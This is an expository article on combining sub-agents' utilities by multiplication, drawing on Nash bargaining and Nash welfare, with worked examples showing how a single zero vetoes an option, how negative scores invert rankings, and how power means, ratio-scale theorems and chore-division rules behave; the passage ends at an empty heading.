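# Multiplying Utilities: How One Score of Zero or Below Can Cancel All the Others, and What Can Be Done About It

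## What does it mean to multiply utilities, and why would anyone do it?

Groups often have to settle on one outcome for members who want different things. One method is to score every outcome for every member, combine each outcome's scores into a single number, and choose the outcome with the highest number. Most people would add the scores. Another option is to multiply them, an idea that goes back to a 1950 paper on bargaining by the mathematician John Nash. Multiplying favours balanced outcomes, and it gives the same ranking whatever units the scores come in. But a score of zero for one member makes the whole product zero, however well everyone else does, and negative scores can reverse the ranking.

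A *sub-agent* is anything whose score goes into the combined number. It can be a person, a moral theory that someone finds partly convincing, one of a person's several goals, or one of the objectives of a designed system.

### What a utility number measures

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one sub-agent. Decision theorists derive it from preferences between lotteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You can't tell from this order whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three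 quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so its utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such a scale exists when a person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons do not run in circles. A small enough change in probability never reverses a clear preference, and a component that two lotteries share does not affect the choice between them. The value of a lottery is then the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

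The 0 and the 1 in the holiday example were arbitrary, however. We could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have 4. In general, if u describes someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Changing b moves the zero and changing a changes the unit, and Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both. The numbers also can't be used to compare how much different people value an outcome. Two travellers can give identical answers about every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

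This matters when we add utilities across sub-agents. The choice of zero doesn't affect how the sums rank outcomes, because giving one sub-agent ten extra points in every outcome raises every total by ten. But the choice of unit can change the ranking. Suppose there are two sub-agents and two outcomes, X with utilities (10, 2) and Y with utilities (5, 5). X has the higher total, 12 to 10. Multiplying the second sub-agent's scores by 100 doesn't change what that sub-agent wants, but the totals become 210 for X and 505 for Y, so Y now ranks higher.

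| Rule | X | Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, original units | 12 | 10 | X |
| Minimum, original units | 2 | 5 | Y |
| Product, original units | 20 | 25 | Y |
| Sum, second score × 100 | 210 | 505 | Y |
| Minimum, second score × 100 | 10 | 5 | X |
| Product, second score × 100 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Y |

The change of units reverses the ranking of X and Y under both the sum and the minimum, but not under the product. This property of the product is called *scale invariance*, and it holds because a product compares outcomes by ratios. Moving from X to Y halves the first sub-agent's score and multiplies the second's by 2.5, so the product rises by a quarter (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25) in any units.

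The product rule does not need a common unit, but it needs a meaningful zero for each sub-agent, because "half as good" makes sense only on a scale with a fixed zero. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Some such assumption is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, which covers the case where every individual's zero and unit are both arbitrary. With three or more alternatives, no method can rank them for every possible set of utilities, follow unanimous preferences, compare each pair without looking at other alternatives, and still avoid making one individual a dictator. Adding avoids this result by assuming that units are comparable, and multiplying avoids it, for positive scores, by assuming a zero.

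### Nash's bargaining problem

In Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, the situation determines where zero lies on each person's utility scale. Two people can cooperate in more than one way, and neither can affect the other without consent. Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities, and the collection of all such pairs is the *feasible set*. It includes the *disagreement point* d, the pair of utilities the two people get if they do not cooperate. Nash sets both of these utilities to zero, so neither scale can be shifted any further and only its unit remains to be chosen.

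Nash also assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This follows if the bargainers can choose a lottery between any two agreements. He further assumes that the set is compact (bounded, with its edges included), so that a highest product exists.

What should two rational people with equal bargaining skill expect to agree on? Nash lays down conditions for an answer and then shows that only one answer meets them. The lecture notes *Bargaining* set these out as four axioms:

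- *Pareto efficiency*: no feasible outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the feasible set and the disagreement point look the same with the two people swapped, both get the same utility.
- *Invariance*: a change of either person's zero or unit changes the numbers in the solution accordingly, but not the agreement behind them.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear, but the solution and the disagreement point remain, the solution stays the same.

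Nash's own list has only three conditions, because the freedom to rescale is already part of his theory of utility. His efficiency condition is also slightly weaker, since it excludes only outcomes that both people could improve on. The unique solution is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), among feasible outcomes with u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂.

For the proof, we set d at zero, take the point with the highest product, and choose each person's unit so that this point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can now have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and (1, 1) otherwise would also be feasible, and its product would be slightly above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and fits inside a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the two people. If the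 whole square were feasible, (1, 1) would be the only efficient and symmetric answer. Cutting the square back to the real feasible set removes only options that were not the solution, so by the independence axiom (1, 1) is still the answer.

The theorem requires that nobody falls below d, but people who borrow the formula sometimes omit this condition. Nash considers only situations in which both people could gain, and he looks for the solution only where neither loses. The proof needs this condition because a change of units can turn a point into (1, 1) only if both gains are already positive. Without it, the formula can also give a high score to outcomes that harm both people, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

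In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and can barter but have no money. Bill's five objects are worth 12 to him in total, and Jack's four are worth 6 to Jack. In the solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Other trades have a slightly higher total gain, 18 instead of 17, but one of them gives Bill 20 and leaves Jack 2 worse off than with no trade. Nash describes the two utility functions as arbitrary, so maximizing the sum would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If Jack's numbers are multiplied by 11, the trade with the highest total gain gives him all nine objects, but the original trade still has the highest product.

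The example also shows why the restriction is needed. If Bill swaps his box for Jack's hat, Bill loses 2 and Jack loses 1. The product of these changes is +2, which would rank the swap above not trading, which has a product of 0, even though the swap leaves both men worse off.

### From a bargain to a measure of welfare

Nothing in the formula limits it to two parties. For n sub-agents with utilities measured from their baselines, *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the utilities:

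(u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n).

It ranks non-negative outcomes in the same order as the plain product, and it stays on the scale of the individual scores. It is about 4.5 for X above and exactly 5 for Y.

Sub-agents can also count unequally. The *weighted geometric mean* raises each utility to a weight before multiplying, with weights that sum to one:

u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ.

Such weights also have a basis in bargaining theory. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the weighted solutions in 1972, and Ehud Kalai derived them in 1977 from three of Nash's axioms, leaving out symmetry. In the example, Y beats X until the first sub-agent's weight passes about 0.57, after which X wins. Changing the units does not move this threshold.

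For positive utilities there is an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so maximising the weighted geometric mean is the same as maximising

w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + … + wₙ log uₙ.

With logarithms, multiplying one sub-agent's scores by 100 adds the same constant to every outcome's total, so the order stays the same. The logarithm also shows the rule's preference for balance. A rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20, so an extra point counts for more when the score is low. But balance here cannot mean equal scores, because the rule ignores units. After the change of units, it still chooses Y, with scores of 5 and 500, over X, with scores of 10 and 200. With equal weights, the same proportional change counts equally for every sub-agent.

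Two standards for judging such rules are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The *strong Pareto principle* requires that an outcome rank higher if it is better for at least one sub-agent and worse for none. The *weak Pareto principle* requires this only if the outcome is better for every sub-agent. The strong principle therefore requires ranking (5, 6) above (5, 5), while the weak principle allows any ranking of the two. When all scores are positive, the product satisfies both principles, because raising any score raises the product. Nguyen, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Decision Making Beyond Arrow's “Impossibility Theorem”*, check the weak principle and conclude that Nash's rule satisfies it. They argue that if every factor is larger, the product is larger, which is true as long as no score is negative.

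Nash asked what bargainers should expect from each other, and answering that does not settle what would be good for a society. To address the second question, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, set zero at an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone in the society, instead of at Nash's disagreement point. They proved that the resulting function meets several criteria of rational social choice.

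Others recommend the product for its results. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) study how to divide goods fairly. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, they place the product at a "sweet spot" between the sum of utilities, which they associate with Jeremy Bentham, and the minimum, which they associate with John Rawls. Ramezani and Endriss, in *Nash Social Welfare in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, value it for combining efficiency with fairness.

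*Fair Bargains* makes a more principled case for the product rule. It accepts the game theorist Ken Binmore's view that Nash's axioms are not themselves axioms of fairness, and argues instead from a test called Suppes–Sen dominance. One outcome dominates another if its utilities can be shuffled among the sub-agents so that it is better for some and worse for none. The product rule is the only scale-invariant solution that never selects a dominated outcome.

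For example, neither X nor Y dominates the other in the original units. But if we multiply the second sub-agent's scores by 2.2, X becomes (10, 4.4) and Y becomes (5, 11). Swapping the two scores in Y gives (11, 5), which beats X on both counts. For any two outcomes with positive scores and different products, some choice of units makes the one with the higher product dominate after such a swap, and no choice makes the one with the lower product dominate. Anyone who accepts the test and regards all units as equally good is therefore committed to ranking these outcomes by their products. The argument is weakest where it combines these two assumptions. Swapping scores between people presupposes that a 5 for one person can stand in for a 5 for another, and someone who thinks that units carry no information across people may well refuse to swap them.

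Nguyen and colleagues offer a simpler reading, in which each utility is the degree to which one participant is happy. The group wants the first participant to be happy *and* the second *and* the third, and multiplication is one of the standard ways to express "and" in fuzzy logic, a form of logic in which statements can be partly true. A high score for one participant can make up for a low score for another, but not for a score of zero, because an "and" statement is false if any part of it is completely false.

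## Why does a single zero cancel every other score?

Three sub-agents and three options are enough to show what a single zero does under the product rule:

| Option | Scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 9, 0) | 18 | 0 |
| Q | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| R | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The product ranks Q first and ties P with R. Replacing the nines in P with nine thousands would change nothing. This property is the *veto at zero*: one utility of zero gives the combined score its lowest value, whatever the other utilities are. (Zero is the lowest value only as long as no score is negative.)

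The tie between P and R violates the strong Pareto principle, because P is better for two sub-agents and worse for none. It doesn't violate the weak principle, because the third sub-agent gets zero either way, so P isn't better for everyone. The problem affects only the order among options that leave someone at zero, and a tie-breaking rule could put P above R without changing anything else. If at least one option gives everyone a positive score, the option with the highest product is always efficient, because any option that was better for some and worse for none would have a higher product.

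The ranking of Q above P is harder to repair. It breaks neither Pareto principle, since the third sub-agent does better under Q. Someone might still find it absurd that the first two should give up 8 points each so that the third can gain 1, and might want to keep the product for positive scores but make an exception that ranks P above Q. Under scale invariance, however, that exception would make the ranking circular. If we change the third sub-agent's unit so that its 1 in Q becomes 1,000, its 0 in P stays 0, so (9, 9, 0) would have to rank above (1, 1, 1,000). But (1, 1, 1,000) ranks above (9, 9, 1), because its product is 1,000 rather than 81, and (9, 9, 1) ranks above (9, 9, 0) by the strong Pareto principle.

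By the same argument, any rule that multiplies positive scores, doesn't depend on their units and satisfies the strong Pareto principle must rank every option with a zero below every option without one.

### Scores just above zero

Changing the zero in P to a small positive number removes the veto, but it may not change the result. The option (9, 9, 0.01) has a product of 0.81 and still loses to Q, while (9, 9, 0.02) has a product of 1.62 and wins. A measurement error of 0.01 in one score is therefore enough to change the outcome. If the scores were added instead, the totals would be 18.01 and 18.02, and the same error would make no difference. Rounding can also change the outcome. If scores are kept to one decimal place, both 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.0, and Q wins in either case.

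A single zero cancels every other score because the rule, in its logarithmic form, adds the scores' logarithms, and a score's logarithm falls without bound as the score approaches zero. Each halving lowers the logarithm by about 0.69, and a positive score can be halved indefinitely. The two nines contribute a fixed log 9 + log 9 ≈ 4.39. Once the third score drops below 1/81, or about 0.012, its logarithm is below −4.39 and the total is below Q's total of zero. Larger scores for the first two would lower this threshold, but never to zero.

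Raising uᵢ by a small amount d raises log uᵢ by about d/uᵢ, so the *marginal weight* of sub-agent i, meaning how much a small gain for it counts, is 1/uᵢ. With utilities of (9, 9, 0.01), the marginal weights are about 0.11 for each of the first two sub-agents and 100 for the third. A tiny gain for the third therefore counts 900 times as much as the same gain for either of the others.

People who use such formulas have noticed the problem. Charity researchers sometimes compare options with a weighted factor model, which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *weighted factor models consider using the geometric mean*, one commenter reports that the research group CEARCH uses geometric means to choose between countries, but warns that multiplying makes a model more sensitive to errors in single parameters. The commenter suggests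 that adding may be better when the data are poor. The marginal weights show that the warning is right only for low scores. An error of 0.01 in a score of 9 changes the product by about 0.1 percent, but the same error in a score of 0.01 can double the product or reduce it to zero. If the errors are proportional to the scores, such as 10 percent of each, an error in a low score does no more harm than an error in a high one.

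Forecasters meet the same effect when they combine probabilities. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Ordinary averaging, or *linear pooling*, yields 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. *Logarithmic pooling* takes the geometric mean for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which yields 75%, 15% and 10%. If the second expert lowers the 5% to 0.05% and moves the difference to the first outcome, linear pooling still gives the second outcome 18%, but logarithmic pooling gives it only about 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents this as a merit because an expert who assigns a very low probability may well know something, but it is a merit only if the low number is reliable.

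### Why a small weight does not help

Giving a sub-agent a smaller positive weight does not stop its zeros from cancelling every other score. The weights are exponents, and zero raised to any positive power is zero, so a sub-agent with a weight of 0.001 has the same veto as one with a weight of 0.9.

If the third sub-agent has weight w and the other two share the remaining 1 − w, an option (9, 9, u) has a weighted geometric mean of 9^(1−w) × u^w. The weighted geometric mean of Q is always 1.

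| Weight of third sub-agent | Score of (9, 9, 0) | Score of (9, 9, 0.01) | Q wins if the third score is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.56 | 0.0000000026 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 8.94 | about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁵⁴ |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | never |

Weights make a large difference at every score except zero. With a weight of 0.001, the third sub-agent's score would need more than 950 zeros after the decimal point to block P. That is far smaller than the smallest positive number a computer normally stores, so software would round it to zero, which would block P. When the weight reaches zero, the sub-agent drops out of the formula and P's score jumps from 0 to 9.

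Weights this small are common. In a group of 1,000 with equal weights, each member has a weight of 0.001. If 999 members get 9 and one gets 0, the group's score is lower than if everyone got 1. A person who weights moral theories by how convincing they are has the same problem, because a theory with a weight of 0.001 can block an option that every other theory recommends.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same property for probabilities. They model a neural network as a combination of sub-agents and combine the sub-agents' probability distributions over outcomes by weighted logarithmic pooling. If any sub-agent with a non-zero weight gives an outcome zero probability, the combined probability is also zero, which they call the "veto effect". Linear pooling can leave the outcome some probability if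 other sub-agents favour it, which they consider a disadvantage. The veto does not arise in their theorems because they assume that every sub-agent gives every outcome a positive probability.

They also point out that splitting a sub-agent into identical copies and dividing its weight among them leaves the pool unchanged, because the exponents add up. A sub-agent with weight 0.9 has the same influence as 900 copies with weight 0.001 each. Yet a score of zero from any one of those copies makes the whole product zero, just as zeros from all 900 would.

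The jump at weight zero is a jump in an option's score, and it does not always produce a jump in what the group chooses. Suppose two people divide $100 and each one's utility is the amount received. If the first has weight w and receives x, the rule maximises

w log x + (1 − w) log(100 − x).

At the maximum, w/x equals (1 − w)/(100 − x), which gives x = 100w. A person with a weight of 0.001 gets ten cents, and this share shrinks smoothly to zero as the weight does. The veto still exists, but the other person has to give up only ten cents to avoid it. In the choice between P and Q, the other two sub-agents have to give up 8 points each to avoid it, because there is no option between P and Q.

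This smoothness holds more generally. If the feasible set is convex and compact, some outcome gives everyone a positive utility, and all weights are positive, then exactly one outcome has the highest weighted geometric mean, and it moves continuously as the weights change. We can also work backwards from an outcome to the weights that select it. Any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, and the geometric weights that make the same outcome optimal are

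wᵢ = aᵢuᵢ / (a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ).

In the division of $100, the a's are equal, so the split (70, 30) needs weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If uᵢ is zero, wᵢ is zero too. The rule therefore chooses an outcome that leaves a sub-agent at zero only if that sub-agent has no weight.

Continuity can fail when several weights reach zero together. Suppose the first sub-agent's utility is fixed, and the second and third divide $60 between them. With weights of 0.0001 and 0.0002 they get $20 and $40, and swapping the weights swaps the amounts. Making both weights a million times smaller changes neither division, because only their ratio matters. But when both weights are exactly zero, every division has the same score, even if the money is thrown away. Whatever division we pick for that case, some weights arbitrarily close to zero lead to a very different one.

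A simple fix is to replace each weight wᵢ with (1 − e)wᵢ + e/n, where e is a small positive number and n is the number of sub-agents. Every sub-agent then has a positive weight, and the chosen outcome always changes smoothly on a convex set. However, a score of zero from any sub-agent now cancels all the others, even if that sub-agent's original weight was zero.

### The product among the power means

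The geometric mean belongs to a larger family of averages, the *power means*:

Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. At p = 0 and every lower value, a single zero makes the whole result zero.

When p is positive, zero raised to the power p is zero, so the third sub-agent adds nothing to the sum, but the others' terms remain. P's power mean is 9 × (2/3)^(1/p), which is 6 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 1/2. Both values are above Q's 1 and R's 0.

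When p is negative, raising zero to the power p means dividing by zero, so we take the limit as a score approaches zero. The score's p-th power grows without bound, and so does the average of the powers. The last step raises this average to the power 1/p, which is also negative, so the result goes to zero. Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, follow the usual convention that for p = 0 and below, the power mean is zero whenever anyone has a utility of zero, which is the natural choice given this limit.

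Q has a power mean of 1 for every p, so any number above 1 in the following table beats it.

| p | Average | (9, 9, 0) | (9, 9, 0.01) | (9, 9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 6 | 6.00 | 6.33 |
| 1/2 | | 4 | 4.13 | 5.44 |
| 0 | geometric | 0 | 0.93 | 4.33 |
| −1 | harmonic | 0 | 0.03 | 2.45 |
| −∞ | minimum | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

A single zero cancels every other score when the total loss from a score falling from 1 to 0 is infinite, because no finite gain for the others can make up for it. This loss is the area under the curve of marginal weights. If we set the marginal weight to 1 at a score of 1, the weight at a score of u is u^(p−1). For positive p the area is 1/p, so the loss is 1 at p = 1, 2 at p = 1/2 and 10 at p = 0.1. At p = 0 the area is infinite, which produces the veto. A marginal weight that grows without limit near zero is not enough to produce one, since the weight at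 p = 1/2 is 1/√u, which also has no upper limit but rises more slowly, so the total loss is finite.

A positive p doesn't guarantee that P wins. At p = 0.1, P's power mean is about 0.16, so it still loses to Q. P wins if its first two scores rise from 9 to 58, whereas under the product no increase in those scores would be enough.

Negative values of p are stricter than the product even when every score is above zero. With three sub-agents, the harmonic mean is never more than three times the lowest score, so an option that gives one of them 0.01 can't score above 0.03, even if the other two get a billion each. Under the product, (11, 11, 0.01) already beats Q. The product is the borderline case, where large enough gains for others can make up for any positive score, however low, but not for a zero.

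The product is also the only member of the family whose ranking doesn't depend on the units of each sub-agent's utilities, as Chaudhury, Garg and Mehta (2020) note in *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Subadditive Valuations*. Using a slightly positive p stops a single zero from cancelling every other score, but it makes the ranking depend on how we scale those utilities.

### The veto and the minimum

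The product's veto applies only when someone is at zero, whereas the minimum disregards everyone above the worst-off at every level of welfare. Both rules rank Q first and P and R tied, but they differ when the third score is positive. The minimum gives (9, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 1) the same score, although the first two sub-agents do far better under the first option, while the product gives them 81 and 1. The minimum also ranks Q above (9, 9, 0.9), because the worst-off sub-agent loses a tenth of a point, while the product ranks (9, 9, 0.9) far higher, at 72.9 to 1.

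An example from Chaudhury and colleagues shows how much maximizing the minimum utility can differ from maximizing the product. Two people divide a number of identical goods, and the second person values all of them together less than the first values a single one. Suppose there are ten goods, each worth 1 to the first person and 0.05 to the second. Maximizing the minimum gives the first person one good and the second person nine, for utilities of 1 and 0.45. The first person gets that one good only because the minimum would otherwise be zero. Maximizing the product gives each person five goods, for utilities of 5 and 0.25, and maximizing the sum gives all ten to the first person.

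## What happens when scores can be negative?

Many scores can fall below zero. A treatment can leave a patient worse off than before, and a household chore is bad for whoever does it. Negative scores cause a more serious error than zeros, which only make the product rule tie options that it should separate. With negative scores, the rule ranks options in the wrong order and can place one option above another that is better for everyone.

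Suppose the third sub-agent gets −1 whatever happens, and the first two can get either 9 each or 1 each. The product of (9, 9, −1) is −81 and the product of (1, 1, −1) is −1, so the rule chooses the second option. A gain for the first sub-agent changes the product by the gain times the other two scores. One of those scores is negative, so the gain lowers the product. The rule therefore violates the strong Pareto principle. It also violates the weak principle, because (1, 1, −1.1) is worse for all three than (9, 9, −1) but has a higher product.

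If two scores are negative, the rule rewards harm. The option (−9, −9, 1) scores 81 and beats Q = (1, 1, 1), which scores 1. It still wins if its third score drops to 0.9, which makes everyone worse off than under Q. Lowering the first sub-agent's score from −9 to −90 makes the product ten times as large.

| Option | Negative scores | Product | Effect on the product of a gain for the first sub-agent |
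|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 1) | 0 | 81 | rises |
| (9, 9, −1) | 1 | −81 | falls |
| (−9, −9, 1) | 2 | 81 | falls |
| (−9, −9, −1) | 3 | −81 | rises |

When all three sub-agents have negative scores, a gain for any of them once again raises the product, but with a fourth negative score, any gain would lower it. Adding a sub-agent that scores every option −1 therefore reverses the whole ranking, even though that sub-agent has no stake in the decision.

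### Why logarithms and roots do not help

The logarithmic form of the rule is undefined for negative scores, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Treating the missing value as minus infinity would extend the veto to all negative scores, so every option with a score at or below zero would tie for last place. But then (−1, −1, −1) would tie with (−9, −9, −9), which violates even the weak Pareto principle. Taking the logarithm after multiplying doesn't help, since (−9, −9, 1) would still rank above Q, with log 81 ≈ 4.39 against log 1 = 0.

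With three sub-agents, the geometric mean is a cube root, which exists for negative numbers. For (9, 9, −1) it is the cube root of −81, about −4.33, and for (1, 1, −1) it is −1. Taking cube roots doesn't change which of two numbers is larger, so (9, 9, −1) still ranks below (1, 1, −1), even though no sub-agent scores it lower. With two sub-agents, the geometric mean is a square root. The product of (9, −1) is negative, so it has no real square root, and for (−4, −4) the geometric mean is 4, the same as for (4, 4).

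With unequal weights, a negative score can stay negative, become positive or have no real value, depending on its weight. A score of −8 raised to the weight 1/3 is −2. Raised to 2/3 it is 4, so the loss counts as a gain. Raised to 0.33 it has no real value, because 0.33 is 33/100 and negative numbers have no real hundredth root.

Other functions are defined for all real scores. For example, adding up the cube roots of the sub-agents' scores would satisfy both Pareto principles. But the ranking would depend on the unit used for each sub-agent's scores, and any function that avoids this problem has a worse one.

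### What scale invariance allows

Suppose two sub-agents score one option (1, −1) and another (−1, 1), and a scale-invariant rule ranks the first option higher. Dividing the first sub-agent's scores by 1,000 and multiplying the second's by 1,000 doesn't change the order, so the rule also ranks (0.001, −1,000) above (−0.001, 1,000). The same holds for any positive factors, so the first sub-agent wins however little it has at stake and however much the other has.

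The two original options, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), can't tie. If they did, doubling the first sub-agent's scores and halving the second's would produce another tie, between (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). But (2, −0.5) is better for both sub-agents than (1, −1), and (−2, 0.5) is worse for both than (−1, 1), so the two ties can't both hold.

Positive scores don't have this problem. A rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling in any unit, so the rule can weigh one sub-agent's doubling against another's halving. A rise from −1 to 1 has no fixed size, because in other units it is a rise from −1,000 to 1,000, or from −0.001 to 0.001.

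Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, worked out which rankings remain possible. Utilities are "ratio-scale measurable" when each sub-agent has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. The ranking must cover all possible lists of scores, without gaps or circles, and must not depend on the units. It must also be continuous, which means that a small enough change in the scores never reverses a strict preference. The result depends on which scores can occur and on which Pareto principle we add:

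| Possible scores | With the weak Pareto principle | With the strong Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| positive only | a weighted product, in which some weights may be zero | a weighted product with positive weights |
| zero or positive | a weighted product, in which some weights may be zero | no ranking |
| all real numbers | one sub-agent is a dictator | no ranking |

The first row strongly supports multiplying positive scores, since no other method meets the conditions. In the second row, the strong Pareto principle conflicts with continuity. With equal weights, (9, 9, e) and (1, 1, 81e) tie for every positive e because their products are equal. As e shrinks to zero, continuity requires (9, 9, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to tie as well, but under strong Pareto (9, 9, 0) must rank higher. A tie-breaking rule that separates them violates continuity.

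Under the dictator in the third row, one option is at least as good as another exactly when the dictator's score for it is at least as high. The other sub-agents' scores don't break ties, so no rule in this row satisfies the strong principle. That principle requires (5, 6) to rank above (5, 5), but if the first sub-agent is the dictator, the two are equally good.

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a shorter proof than Weymark and Tsui's. It is easiest to follow with two sub-agents. We compare each option with (0, 0), which rescaling doesn't change. Rescaling can turn any option with signs (+, −) into any other option with those signs, so either all are better than (0, 0) or all are worse. (They can't all tie with it, because some of them are better for both sub-agents than others.) The same holds for the signs (−, +).

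Both kinds cannot be worse than (0, 0), with any loss outweighing any gain. If they were, (0, −1) would be worse than (0, 0), because (1, −0.5) is better than (0, −1) for both sub-agents and would still be worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) would also be worse than (−d, 0) for a small enough d. In the same way, (−d, 0) would be worse than (0, 0), and therefore worse than (0, −e) for a small enough e. But multiplying the second sub-agent's scores by e turns the comparison of (0, −1) with (−d, 0) into one of (0, −e) with (−d, 0), so (0, −e) would have to be the worse one, which is a contradiction.

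By a mirror-image argument, the two kinds can't both be better than (0, 0). One kind is therefore better and the other worse, so the sign of a single sub-agent's score determines how an option compares with (0, 0). Nebel extends this to all pairs of options. Rescaling can shrink the other sub-agent's scores towards zero without changing the ranking, so by continuity those scores make no difference.

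Giving up continuity doesn't help much, because the example with (1, −1) and (−1, 1) doesn't rely on it. We can instead keep the scores from going negative, for instance by setting the baseline low enough, or compare units across sub-agents. Nebel suggests that the theorem may be the strongest argument for the view that an acceptable continuous ranking needs such comparisons. He also notes that some philosophers and economists, himself included, doubt that a ranking must ignore units merely because they carry no information across people.

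### Sharing out burdens

The theorem is about ranking all conceivable lists of scores. A rule that only has to choose from the available options can also take into account what those options are. Economists who study the division of chores have found a scale-invariant rule of this kind that has no dictator.

For chores, it is easier to work with *disutility*, the size of a negative utility written as a positive number. Suppose two people share ten hours of cleaning, and each hour has a disutility of 1. The product of their disutilities is 25 if they do five hours each and 0 if one of them does everything. Maximising the product gives the even split, but it also favours more unpleasant work, since increasing each person's disutility from 5 to 6 raises the product from 25 to 36.

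Minimising the product has a different flaw. Sparing one person entirely brings the product to zero, its lowest possible value, however large the other person's burden is, so (0, 10) ties with (0, 1,000). Even when nobody can be spared entirely, minimising the product favours lopsided divisions, because cutting a burden from 2 to 1 halves the product, just as cutting one from 20 to 10 does.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) approach the problem through markets in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*. To divide goods, we can give everyone the same amount of play money and set prices so that people's favourite affordable bundles use up the goods exactly. Economists call this a *competitive equilibrium* with equal incomes. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everyone could have bought it. Eisenberg and Gale proved that this division also maximises the product of utilities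 if utilities are concave and continuous and doubling a bundle doubles its value. With chores, the prices become wages. Everyone has to earn the same amount and picks the least unpleasant way to do it.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues extend this to mixtures of goods and bads, including items that some people like and others dislike. Each person's utility is zero before the division. The rule then depends on where this starting point lies relative to the *efficient frontier*, the set of all efficient outcomes:

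- *Positive case*: everyone who likes any of the possible bundles can end up above zero at the same time, while the rest stay at zero. The competitive division then maximises the product of utilities among such outcomes, and the resulting utilities are unique.
- *Null case*: the starting point is itself efficient. Everyone ends up at zero.
- *Negative case*: the frontier contains outcomes that put everyone below zero. The competitive divisions are the *critical points* of the product of disutilities among those outcomes, and there can be many.

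In the positive case, the product leaves out people who can't benefit from anything. If two people like a cake and a third dislikes it, the first two get half each and the third gets nothing. Including the third person's zero would make every product zero.

At a critical point on a smooth frontier, moving a little work from one person to another leaves the product unchanged to a first approximation. With two people, this means one person's burden rises by the same percentage as the other's falls. The product can have a peak, a dip, or a flat spot on a slope there. At a kink in the frontier, the percentages need not match, as long as the slope of the product's contour line lies between the frontier's slopes on either side.

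*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives two small cases that show why these restrictions are necessary. In one, two people, here called Ann and Ben, have to divide a pleasant item and an unpleasant one, and can split both. The pleasant item is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the unpleasant one is worth −2 to Ann and −5 to Ben. Both can gain, so this is a positive case. Ann takes all of the unpleasant item and three quarters of the pleasant one, which gives her a score of 1 and Ben a score of 1/4.

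The product of these utilities is 1/4. If we allowed utilities below zero, the product rule would favor giving the pleasant item to Ben and splitting the unpleasant one 40% to Ann and 60% to Ben. Their utilities would then be −0.8 and −2, with a product of 1.6.

If the unpleasant item gives Ann a disutility of 5 instead of 2, she and Ben can no longer both gain. In the efficient outcomes that put both below zero, Ann has all of the pleasant item, they share the unpleasant one, and their disutilities add up to 1. Among these outcomes, the only critical point of the product is the even split, where Ann does 90% of the unpleasant item and each ends up at −1/2. Minimising the product would put one of them at 0 and the other at −1. Maximising it over all outcomes, including inefficient ones, would leave both at −2, because it would give the pleasant item to Ben, who values it less.

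### Many solutions

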